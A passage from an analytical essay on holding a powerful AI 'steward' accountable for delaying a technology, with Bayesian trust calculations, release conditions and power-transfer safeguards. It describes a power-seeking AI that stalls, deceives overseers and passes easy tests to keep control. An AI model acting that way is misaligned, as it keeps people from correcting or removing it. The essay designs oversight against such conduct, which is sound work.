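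| An end date that shifts the burden of proof | Fifty years, with no consequence for missing it | 200 years, with a possible relaunch | The next stage opens unless voters agree to wait |
| Partial release | Only if the steward supplies medicine | Medicine and material plenty | Mild enhancement, then strong enhancement for a small group |
| Visible work on removing the danger | Building defences | Protection while people do research | Public targets every few years |
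| Outside checking | None | Suggestions from thoughtful people | Inspectors and laboratories that it cannot switch off |
| Costs borne by the steward | None | Slow growth in its own intelligence | Loss of some power whenever it misses a target |

A release condition is a test, stated in advance, that ends a delay or moves it to the next stage when it is met. A steward should not be able to add conditions later, but an honest one might discover an unforeseen danger. That danger could be grounds for a separate delay, with its own evidence and end date. A steward could still invent one danger after another, but people would at least see how often it claimed a new one.

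People can also check, without any scientific knowledge, whether the steward's restrictions fit the danger it names. Fear of new weapons might explain why it withheld strong enhancement from billions of people, but not why it punished people for criticising the delay.

Shifting the burden of proof means that extending a delay requires a fresh decision. If the steward failed to persuade voters to extend it by the end date, the next stage would begin automatically, rather than general release. Voters could also make each extension harder to approve, requiring half the votes for the first, 60% for the second and two-thirds for the third. Another rule would limit each extension to half the length of the period before it, so that an initial delay of 15 years could never reach 30 in total. But that limit would apply even if the danger were real and nearly everyone wanted to wait, so raising the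 required majority seems better.

Public targets let people notice failure early. The steward expects to cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% in fifty years. If the risk falls by the same proportion each year, it should be about 0.63% after ten years and 0.32% after twenty-five. If the steward still put it at 1% after ten years, people would know forty years before the deadline that its plan was wrong or that it had not carried the plan out. Since the steward could announce a lower number without reducing the risk, it should also have to show the improvement in mock attacks that other people design.

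It is difficult to make the steward sacrifice something for a delay because an AI may not care about money or comfort. But a steward that wanted to stay in charge would care about losing control, so it should have to give up some of its control. Limiting its improvement during the delay would be especially useful, since this would also help keep parity possible. Goertzel's nanny has such a limit, though he included it to keep the nanny's goals stable.

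### How quickly should trust fall?

Missed deadlines are evidence of stalling, but honest stewards miss deadlines too. Bayes' rule shows how much a miss should change people's minds. Suppose they think at first that the steward is equally likely to be honest or a staller. An honest steward misses any given deadline 30% of the time because the work is hard, while a staller misses 90% of its deadlines. If *t* is people's trust before a miss, meaning the probability they give to the steward's being honest, their trust afterwards should be

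0.3*t* / (0.3*t* + 0.9(1 − *t*))

Starting from 50%, trust that the steward is honest falls to 25% after one missed deadline, 10% after two and about 4% after three. Each miss divides the odds of honesty by three, because a staller is three times as likely to miss. Each deadline met multiplies the odds by seven, because an honest steward meets 70% of deadlines and a staller only 10%. After two misses followed by one met deadline, trust would recover to about 44%.

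These figures assume that an honest steward's misses are independent, but the same unsolved problem may cause several in a row. Suppose an honest steward that has missed one deadline has an 80% chance of missing the next, because the work is harder than it expected. The last column of the table shows that misses after the first would then hardly lower trust.

| Missed deadlines in a row | Trust starting at 50% | Trust starting at 90% | Trust starting at 50%, if honest misses tend to repeat |
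|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 23% |
| 3 | 4% | 25% | 21% |

People should set deadlines for several separate pieces of work, so that one hard problem cannot explain every missed deadline. Their initial trust in the steward also matters. If the steward had kept the peace for decades, they might start with 90% trust and still have 50% after two missed deadlines, by which point the delay might have lasted twenty years.

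A steward that wants to keep power might still be right about the danger, so distrust of the steward doesn't show that the treatment is safe. If people decide that it is stalling, they should set aside its estimate of one in a hundred and rely on whatever other evidence they have, which may point to a higher or lower risk.

### How a clever staller would pass

A staller that understood this calculation would avoid missing nine deadlines in ten by proposing tests it could pass without giving anything up, such as publishing an annual report, holding a consultation or building another monitoring station. If it passed these tests as often as an honest steward would, people would learn nothing from the results, and their trust should stay at 50%.

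People who did not realise this could end up worse off than if they had set no tests. Suppose they still believed that a staller would meet only one deadline in ten. After the steward passed three easy tests, they would put the odds that it was honest at 343 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. Their trust would then fall below 50% only after it missed six important deadlines in a row. If the deadlines were ten years apart, that would take sixty years, longer than the original delay.

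People could use tests that a staller would be reluctant to pass, such as asking the steward to give outside researchers a laboratory it cannot switch off. Suppose an honest steward would agree 90% of the time and a staller only 20%. If people initially thought the two were equally likely, agreement would raise the probability that the steward is honest to 82%, and refusal would lower it to 11%. A staller would be reluctant to pass any test that permanently moves power from the steward to people, because passing enough of them would leave it unable to stall.

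An honest steward might still have a good reason to refuse, because researchers checking its claim that a certain weapon is possible might have to learn how to make one. The 90% figure would then be too high, and a refusal would be weaker evidence of the steward's motives. People could reduce this problem by letting the laboratory test defences and treatments freely while a few closely watched researchers examined the most dangerous claims.

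A steward that wants to stall might also hand over a great deal of power but keep control of the final stage. People should therefore ask for the most important transfers of power early. Otherwise, a steward could pass ten small tests and refuse the large one in year forty, after it had already gained most of the delay it wanted.

### What could people do if the steward failed the tests?

Goertzel imagines someone asking what would happen if people noticed a fatal flaw in the AI nanny just after launching it, when it was too late to undo the mistake, and he answers "Oops."

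Even an off switch might not help much. Using it would end the delay, but it would also end people's protection against weapons and rival AIs, and the steward would know that they were reluctant to use it. A threat to remove the steward's powers one at a time would be more believable. People might take back some laboratories after the first failure and control of some robots after the second, while leaving the defences running. They could do this only if they had kept the means to do so.

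People could also arrange in advance for control of the treatment to pass from the steward to human institutions. In the fifty-year case the treatment already exists, so the steward could encrypt the instructions and divide the key among twelve institutions, any seven of which could decrypt them together. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. The steward would need to control six institutions to block a release, and anyone trying to release the treatment too early would need to control seven. But a steward far more capable than people might persuade all twelve, and people would also need their own laboratories to make the treatment. An honest steward might agree to this arrangement at the start, so asking it would be a useful test.

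Rivalry could help too, as Mill thought it did in politics. If two stewards shared the job of protecting people and neither controlled all the laboratories, each could examine the other's reasons for delay. This would fail if they made the same mistakes or agreed to share power, and a conflict between them might be more dangerous than the enhancement they were guarding against.

Colonised peoples could also look for allies outside the empire that ruled them. The General Assembly had admitted Mali and Nigeria only weeks before it adopted the 1960 declaration, so countries that had just left colonial rule could vote on how others would leave it. Under a steward that looked after the whole world, people would have no outside allies and only the powers they had kept from the beginning. Before they agree to wait, they should therefore settle who holds the laboratories, the key and the right to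 end the delay.
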